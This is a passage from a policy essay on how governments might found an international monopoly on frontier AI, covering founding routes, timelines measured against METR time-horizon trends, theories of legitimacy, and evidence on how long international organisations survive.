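| Working enforcement | 6–24 E | 6–24 E | 6–24 E | 3–24 E |
| **Total** | **15–51** | **27–73** | **20–120** | **4–53** |
| Clock starts with | The crisis | The first talks | The government's first move | A decisive lead |

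The totals assume that governments must ratify a ban before they can enforce it, and must find money before they can buy chips. In a crisis or an alliance, both sequences and the merger run in parallel once there is a treaty text, so the total depends on whichever of the three takes longest. A national project gathers its money, companies and chips first, then negotiates with other countries.

The lower totals are optimistic, because none of the earlier bodies had to shut down a profitable industry. Intelsat's first members could skip ratification, but they were not banning anything. The enforcement figures are the least certain. The International Atomic Energy Agency took about four years from its founding to adopt its first inspection rules, twice the longest time in the table. Enforcement for AI might be quicker, because large data centres are easier to find than uranium. Belfield wrote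 in 2024 that his proposed institutions might take "years or decades", as the nuclear ones had.

In the fastest version of the crisis route, passing and enforcing the ban takes ten of the 15 months. An alliance that moved equally fast would spend most of its time waiting for chips. The leader's bargain looks quick only because its timeline leaves out the years the leader spent getting ahead.

### How fast AI is improving

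METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of their progress. It hires skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

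*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next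 year.

The estimate is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its later figures suggest that the intern is unreliable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026)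 points out that the agents also failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involved in running models.

Google DeepMind has been more cautious. Decrypt reported in October that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

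Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours with the length of real task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, which his ratios imply is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses, but that could hardly explain all of such a large gap.

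### What a delay costs

If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over a delay of m months. The table shows how much they would grow in the time that three earlier agreements took, at this rate and at two slower rates that METR (2026) published in January: doubling every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023, and every 197 days (6.5 months) over the whole period it had measured.

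| Delay | Earlier agreement that took this long | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Chernobyl conventions, from accident to adoption | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 13 months | International Energy Agency, from embargo to signing | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 months | UN Charter, from first commitment to entry into force | 100 | 48 | 13 |

At the fastest rate, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 71 hours after five months, eight working weeks after 13 months, and more than a year of full-time work after 24 months. Models would therefore change greatly while diplomats negotiated a treaty. The drafters would need a way to change technical limits without renegotiating the treaty, or the limits could go out of date as quickly as MAGIC's 2023 threshold did.

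The crisis route's 15 months would mean an eighteenfold increase. If a crisis happened today and every later step took the shortest time in the table, the monopoly would be working in March 2028, the month by which OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. An alliance that started talks today would need until March 2029.

### Why the extrapolation may fail

Progress could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that the fast trend would end that year or the next, once reinforcement learning used such a sizable share of developers' computing power that they could no longer expand it so quickly. The trend had not ended by November. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back research after AI has automated the researchers' work. He is confident that full automation is closer than he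 had thought, but much less confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Even without one, he expects automation to make progress two or three times faster, so progress could also be faster than the trend.

The measurements are a further source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's earlier results in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, a shift of that size equals a little over four months of progress, about as long as the Chernobyl negotiations took.

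A tenfold increase in time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so the easier range cannot account for the growth since then.

A time horizon also doesn't measure danger, so a hundredfold increase in horizons doesn't mean a hundred times the danger. METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. How dangerous a model is also depends on who has it, what it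 can connect to and how well its developers control it. A model with a ten-hour horizon that anyone can download may do more harm than one with a longer horizon on an isolated computer.

It is also hard to say which horizon matters most. AI Futures Project once used horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any does.

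The same group's forecasts have changed a good deal. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

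In November, METR's findings on Anthropic led the group to revise its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

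Similarly, Cotra guessed in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Her January guess was close to METR's figure of 27 hours in November, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

The forecasts can move by more than a year in three months, so they can't show whether a 15-month path is short enough. If the November forecast is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive before governments could complete any of the first three routes from scratch. If Google's experience is a better guide, a crisis or an alliance could still lead to a monopoly in time, provided the process started soon and went well.

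### When each route opens and closes

The crisis route depends on an event that nobody can schedule. It is available only until attention fades, which may be long before the 15 months are over, so governments would need to sign a binding agreement in the first few months after the event. If the crisis comes late, dangerous model weights may already have spread, and a ban on new training would then no longer be enough.

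An alliance could begin talks now, but it has to finish them while the United States still needs its allies' chips and before it is settled who leads in AI. It also has a financial deadline. Forethought thinks that once the largest training runs cost $1 trillion, probably by the end of the decade, governments may find it politically difficult to pay for one, let alone the bigger ones it wants.

The American or Chinese government could start a national project whenever it chose, but it would have only a limited time to open the project to others. At first there would be little to share, and later the leading country might no longer need partners. A government could avoid having to act within that time by writing the terms of entry into law at the start.

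Of the routes, a leader's bargain becomes possible last, and it may be available only briefly. At the current pace of AI development, the opportunity would last roughly as long as the lead. If the lead is about eight months, as CAISI estimated in April, the fastest bargain would take half that time, and the slowest would take almost four years longer than the lead. The lead could grow if AI sped up its own development, but theft could end it immediately. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights too.

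### Combining the routes

A crisis could shorten the alliance route by removing its slowest steps. Suppose a serious accident happens in March 2027. Within a month, the president uses the Defense Production Act to direct the leading developers and their chips into one project. In August the United States and its allies sign an interim agreement that takes effect at once, as Intelsat's did for most of its first members. By February 2028 inspectors have accounted for the members' chips, and the alliance makes China an offer.

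This would take 11 months instead of 27, because the accident makes the long effort to persuade Washington unnecessary and the project uses existing chips instead of waiting for new ones. Horizons would still grow about eightfold in that time. The plan also assumes that courts allow the president's orders and that members' existing laws let them ban outside projects.

The order of events creates a risk for the allies, too. After the first month, the United States would have a national project and might decide that it no longer needed them. They would be safer if they had agreed on terms with Washington before the accident.

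Governments could also slow AI down while they negotiated. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If only American companies paused, Chinese developers would close an eight-month lead about halfway through the crisis route's 15 months. Halving the pace of progress would also help, because horizons would grow about fourfold in 15 months instead of eighteenfold. The limits Amodei and Altman have proposed could therefore give governments more time to set up a monopoly, though neither proposed them for that purpose.

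### What preparation could shorten

A treaty drafted in advance would shorten the negotiations, as existing guidelines did after Chernobyl. It would save more time if officials from the main countries had already discussed it. The coalition of democracies that Forethought proposes could also meet within days of a crisis, with its members' disagreements already written down.

An interim agreement would speed up the ban itself only if each government had drafted its own law in advance.

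A chip registry would probably save the most time, because enforcement is the longest step in the fast version of the crisis route. In Belfield's plan, governments first give every advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner. They then track sales and make random checks, and later add monitoring features to the chips. Only the first two stages would need to be in place before a crisis.

Governments could also shorten the wait for compute. They could order chips in advance, as in Belfield's plan, and commission power plants and waive environmental restrictions, as Forethought suggests. These measures would also speed up AI development, but MacAskill would accept that in exchange for more control over it.

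With all this done, the fastest crisis route might take six months: two to settle the text, two to pass the laws and two to turn the registry into a working inspection system. By these estimates, horizons would grow about threefold in that time instead of eighteenfold.

If a treaty took effect when AI crossed an agreed threshold, somebody would also have to notice in time that it had. Anthropic's risk report in August concluded that its July models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that they might well have. A dispute that long would use up about half of the six months, so governments would need to appoint an outside judge beforehand and give it access to the companies' unreleased models.

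## Does the way it is founded decide how legitimate and lasting it is?

Even if governments set up a monopoly in time, it could lack the right to rule, or lose its members or its powers within a few years. Its founders choose who has to agree, who gets votes and how the terms can change later. These choices probably affect how legitimate the monopoly is and how long it lasts, but people also judge an organisation by what it does.

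### The right to rule and belief in that right

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. An AI monopoly could have either kind of legitimacy without the other. For example, a popular board might be hiding a dangerous training run, or a fair and careful board might lose public support because of a false rumour.

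If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to follow its rules even when they disagree with one of them, much as club members have a reason to follow the rules they agreed to when they joined. So if a legitimate monopoly told a laboratory to stop a training run, the laboratory would have a reason to stop even if its staff thought the run was safe.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy from decisions that solve their problems. An alliance that gave every member a vote and then lost control of its model would have only input legitimacy, while a leading country that cured diseases worldwide without consulting anyone would have only output legitimacy.

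Buchanan and Keohane think that the consent of governments matters but cannot be the only test of an institution's legitimacy. Many governments abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Democracies do have legitimacy, but a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining. It would suffer badly outside the World Trade Organization, for example, so its membership is hardly voluntary. Democracies also tend to neglect the interests of foreigners. A worldwide democracy would avoid that problem, but the conditions for one do not exist.

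Buchanan and Keohane's own standard combines several requirements. Democracies that respect rights should keep consenting to the institution, perhaps by reaffirming the treaty from time to time. The institution must not persist in serious injustice, it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its conduct must roughly match its stated rules and goals. Outsiders also need enough information to check whether it meets these requirements and to challenge its goals. Buchanan and Keohane compare officials who withhold such information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

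An AI monopoly would have difficulty meeting this last requirement because it would have to keep its model weights and training methods secret. It could still publish its votes, its reasons and most of its safety tests, and let inspectors with security clearance see the rest. Under the requirement to provide benefits, Buchanan and Keohane doubt an institution's legitimacy if a feasible alternative would do much better. But a monopoly outlaws the alternatives, so nobody could find out whether one would do much better.

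They also wrote their standard for bodies like the World Trade Organization, which do only a small part of what governments do. An AI project that might become a world government should presumably meet a stricter one.

### What the public might accept

Researchers have used survey experiments to find out why people accept international authority. They randomly give people different descriptions of an organisation and compare their answers. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* describes one such experiment, which covered economic, security and climate organisations and was run in four countries in different parts of the world. Both an organisation's procedures and its performance affected whether people thought it was legitimate.

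However, Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations?* explains that these qualities mattered for the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but not for the UN's climate body. People's existing beliefs about climate change probably determined what they thought of that body. If AI became as divisive as climate change, a well-designed monopoly might win few people over.

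In a larger project, *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries that together have more than half of the world's population. Oxford's politics department reports high support for a democratic world government that would deal with issues such as climate change, peace and poverty. Supportive countries included China, India, Russia, Egypt, France and Britain. The United States was the exception, according to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy.

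That exception matters a good deal for AI, because every route needs American consent or starts with American power. But the question was hypothetical and did not mention frontier AI, and people who like the idea of a world government may still object if it closes a laboratory in their own country.

In *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, Ghassim surveyed people in 17 countries and found that most do not see global governance as highly undemocratic, although many scholars do. The public might therefore accept an AI monopoly run by a few governments fairly easily. Public acceptance would make the monopoly legitimate in the sociological sense, but it would not show that those governments had the right to run it.

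### How long international organisations last

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist, has counted the international organisations that governments have created since 1815, including only those with at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular meetings. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite her finding that 218 of the 561, or 39 per cent, no longer exist. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half ended within 20 years. Only four ended because their treaties expired, while 48 stopped doing anything.

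Organisations with many members from all over the world survived better than regional ones, and those doing technical work survived better than those concerned with security. An AI monopoly would do technical work for reasons of security, so it is hard to say which group it would resemble. Like most organisations, it would be most likely to fail in its first few decades, which would probably include the most dangerous stage of AI development.

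Debre and Dijkstra looked more closely at 150 of these organisations. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor and nine had joined another organisation. A large staff was the best protection. In their main results for the years since 1945, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff faced about a ninth of the risk of dying in any given year that smaller ones did. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including one each after German rearmament, the Second World War and the end of the Cold War.

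The staff may not have kept these organisations alive, since governments may hire more people for organisations they already intend to keep. But officials do sometimes fight for their organisation's survival. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency persuaded other countries to pay more. An AI monopoly might benefit less from such efforts than its size suggests. MacAskill's project would hire companies to build its models, so most of the experts would work for a contractor and might not care whether the organisation above them survived.

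*What Kills International Organizations?* identifies external shocks as a leading cause of death for these organisations. Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of war between members, economic decline or shifts in power, but they agree that a big enough shock can kill even a large organisation. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts 21 major organisations that have died since 1815. The arrival of superintelligence could easily be a bigger shock than any in these studies.

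Departing members can also cause an organisation to collapse. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that the risk rises with the share of members that leave, but that the organisation usually survives when the dominant country in a region leaves, and that the country often comes back after reforms. This is less reassuring for an AI monopoly, because a dominant country that left might keep the data centres, the engineers and a copy of the model, whereas one that leaves an ordinary organisation takes its money.

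An organisation can also survive without achieving its purpose. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations meant to increase trade among their members. She classed an organisation as a "zombie" if it still operated but its members traded less than their size, distance and other basic features would predict. About 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. Trade is a rough measure, since an organisation may be useful in other ways.

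Gray argues that organisations stay alive when they can attract good staff and let them make decisions. The founders' choice of headquarters can therefore affect recruitment for decades. Caribbean governments put the secretariat of their trade organisation, CARICOM, in Guyana when the country was fairly prosperous. Guyana later became poor and violent, and the secretariat struggled to recruit senior staff.

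A zombie AI monopoly could be dangerous, not just a waste of money like a zombie trade organisation. The monopoly's board might go on meeting and sharing out profits while members secretly trained frontier models and everyone else thought the ban was working.

None of these studies tested the four founding routes or sorted organisations by whether they began in a crisis, among a few allies, or on terms that one powerful country set. Debre and Dijkstra recorded which clauses each treaty contained at the start, and Gray considered where founders put the headquarters. Comparing the routes therefore means relying on individual cases and on reasoning about what each government would want.

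### The four routes compared

| Route | Who consents | Who is left out | Who can leave | What holds members in | Likeliest way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | The main AI powers, in a hurry | Small states, and parliaments with no time for debate | Any major power, once the fear fades | Fear at first, then inspections and chip controls | Members drift away, or keep emergency powers for good |
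| Alliance | A few democracies | China and most of the world | Any ally, but without the model | Chips, profits and votes | A rival bloc builds its own system |
| National project, then opened | One government, with partners joining later | Everyone else until the project leads | The host, at little cost | Access that the host controls | The host takes back control or never shares it |
| Leader's bargain | The leader, and rivals with poor alternatives | Countries that refuse the terms | Only the leader can leave safely | The leader's superiority | Rivals stop obeying when the lead shrinks, or can never stop |

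The crisis route could have the best claim to consent, because it might include both the United States and China. But governments would be agreeing under pressure and with little public debate. Buchanan and Keohane accept that an institution may fall short of their standard and still be legitimate if the alternative is grim enough and it can correct its faults. That would excuse a hasty founding at first, but less so over time.

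Officials who get special powers in an emergency often keep them. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. International bodies can also keep powers they first used in a crisis. Debre and Dijkstra point out that the World Health Organization took the lead during the SARS outbreak that began in 2002, and later formalized its emergency powers. Those powers are weaker than the power to shut down laboratories. If an AI board had that power, it would be safer for the power to lapse unless countries that did not host the project voted to renew it.

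The main danger for an alliance comes from countries outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Members may also set up a rival if they feel they have too little influence. In 2010 IMF members agreed to give China and other emerging economies more votes, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a separate lender with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany. Although an additional lender can be useful, a rival frontier AI project would end the monopoly.

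On the national route, partners depend on the country where the data centres are. In July 1956 Egypt seized the Suez Canal from a company whose shareholders were mostly British and French. Britain and France invaded with Israel's help, but the United States made them withdraw, and Egypt kept the canal and compensated the shareholders. If the United States hosted an AI project and seized it from its partners, no stronger country could make it give anything back.

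A bargain that rests only on the leader's superiority may end suddenly. In 1989 the Soviet Union stopped using force to keep allied governments in power, and by the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact, its military alliance with them, and Comecon, their shared economic organisation, had both dissolved. If a leader in AI never lost its superiority, its arrangement might last indefinitely. But that would not be evidence of its legitimacy, because leaving would do any member too much harm.

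Buchanan and Keohane argue that support is likely to be more stable if people have moral reasons for it, because interests change and threats stop being believable. By this reasoning, the alliance and crisis routes start with an advantage. Ikenberry's theory of restrained victors suggests that a leader could gain some of the same advantage by accepting real limits on its power. Belfield also ranked his allied partnership as more legitimate than a national project or a private one, the only other options he compared.

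### Can an unequal founding be repaired?

The UN's history suggests that founding privileges last. In 1945 five countries gave themselves a veto in the Security Council. Many smaller countries objected, so the founders included a procedure for calling a conference to review the Charter and required the General Assembly to consider calling one after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold the conference and set up a committee to arrange it, but the conference has never taken place. In 1963 the Assembly voted to add four seats to the Council, all temporary and without a veto. Any change to the veto needs the agreement of all five countries that have it.

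The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted in much the same way. It recognises five nuclear powers and bars every other member from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty came into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. They might have used that decision to change an unequal bargain, but in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely. The other members got political promises, including one about disarmament, but the five still have their weapons. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers has joined it.

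The opposite view is that later changes or good results can make up for a bad start. Intelsat's renegotiation is the best example of a leader giving up a majority. The IMF's reform was more modest, because the United States kept enough votes to block the most important decisions. The United States agreed to both changes, and in Intelsat's case it wanted other countries' goodwill.

These examples are compatible because countries with special rights are sometimes willing to share them when they still want something from the others, but rarely lose them against their will. The founders' most important choice may therefore be the rule for changing the treaty. MacAskill's rule would let the United States block any amendment it disliked.

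Good results can increase public support, as the survey experiments suggest, but good results are not a substitute for asking for consent. A monopoly that cured cancer would be popular in countries that had no say in it, but those countries would still have a fair complaint if it later made a decision that harmed them.

### A promise to renegotiate

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued that governments put time limits in treaties when they are unsure who will gain from them. A permanent agreement might leave one government losing for ever. Agreeing to renegotiate after some years limits how much any of them can lose, so they are more willing to sign. Her main case was the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers wanted it to be permanent, but countries such as Italy and West Germany feared the effect on their security and nuclear industries,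 so they compromised on 25 years.

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos examined a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, security, the environment and human rights, and found that governments facing more uncertainty were more likely to choose flexible terms. This is good evidence about why governments include such terms, but weaker evidence that the terms work.

Debre and Dijkstra tested directly whether clauses that let members amend a treaty or make it expire affect survival, and found no significant effect. However, they combined the two types of clause, and their sample contained only 36 deaths. Their estimate is consistent with such clauses cutting the risk of death by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Renegotiation clauses may still help, but the study gives no reason to count on them.

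In their Forethought note on world government, MacAskill and Hadshar want an AI project to begin under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Their main reason is that designing a good world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with help from advanced AI. A temporary treaty also avoids making the founders' mistakes permanent.

Until then, they would fix each country's share of the votes. Otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, for example with digital citizens. They admit that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair if populations changed a lot. The permanent treaty would have to deal with this, and the countries with too many votes would have the most to lose from any correction.

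The deadline for permanent terms in Forethought's draft treaty depends partly on when AGI arrives, and an expert committee would judge when that had happened if necessary. But the draft does not specify who would appoint the committee, or what would happen if the deadline passed without permanent terms.

The second gap is more serious. If the talks fail and the temporary terms continue, the United States keeps its majority and has little reason to compromise. If the treaty expires instead, the ban on rival projects also ends, and whoever controls the data centres has the advantage. To avoid both outcomes, the founders could agree that the American share will automatically fall to 40 per cent on a fixed date unless members agree otherwise. This would give the United States a reason to negotiate, as long as it still felt bound by the treaty.

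The way the monopoly is founded might not decide how legitimate or lasting it is. A government or board that controlled superintelligence could ignore the deadline for giving power back, and perhaps nobody could enforce it. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that giving power back would be the project's own choice. By then the United States might no longer need its partners' goodwill, which it had needed when it renegotiated Intelsat.

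An earlier deadline would help. Members could settle the permanent terms before the project trained any system able to automate AI research, while each founder could still do some harm by leaving. But they would lose much of the benefit of waiting, because they would know less and have less capable AI to advise them. It seems better to accept that loss for the few terms that protect members from one another, such as voting shares and control of the off switches, and to settle the rest later.

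### Why only democracies?

In the same Forethought note, MacAskill and Hadshar propose limiting control to a coalition of democracies. They argue that the United States would probably refuse to give up as much power as a global democracy would require, and might then build AGI alone.

They also think worldwide membership would add less than it seems to. Most of the beings whose interests matter are animals, digital minds or people not yet born, who would have no vote in either case. And they measure the diversity of moral views by factors of ten. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds eight factors of ten, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

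Their most controversial argument is that a global project would be more likely to turn authoritarian. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army. In the countries most likely to join MacAskill's project, only 31 per cent did.

People in the countries left out could reply that the nine proposed founders have about 760 million inhabitants, or roughly 9 per cent of the world's population. A measure by which excluding the other 91 per cent is a small loss may reflect the variety of people's opinions, but it leaves out their claim to a say in something that could kill them. If the project lost control of its AI, they would face much of the danger whether or not their governments had joined.

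The case for democracies also doesn't explain this list of founders. India is a democracy with more people than all nine founders combined, and France is a democracy with nuclear weapons and a leading AI industry, but neither meets MacAskill's criteria. He calls his group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control.

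The survey about strong leaders is also weaker evidence than it looks. Almost a third of people in the likely member countries gave the same answer. Ghassim and Pauli found high support for a democratic world government in China, Russia and Egypt, but not in the United States, which would have a majority of the votes. Evidently, either people can want a strong leader at home and democracy above the national level, or their answers depend on which question they are asked.

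Buchanan and Keohane would not fully accept either side's position. They reject a rule that every state must consent, because it would give tyrannies a veto. But they also think consent from democracies is not enough, since rich democracies may run an institution in ways that hurt the world's poorest people. MacAskill's plan offers outsiders money, access and a promise to respect their sovereignty, but no formal way to question what the project does. The founders could add one without giving up much control. They could publish the reasons for major decisions, require the board to answer objections from any country, and let outside experts check whether the project was keeping its promises.
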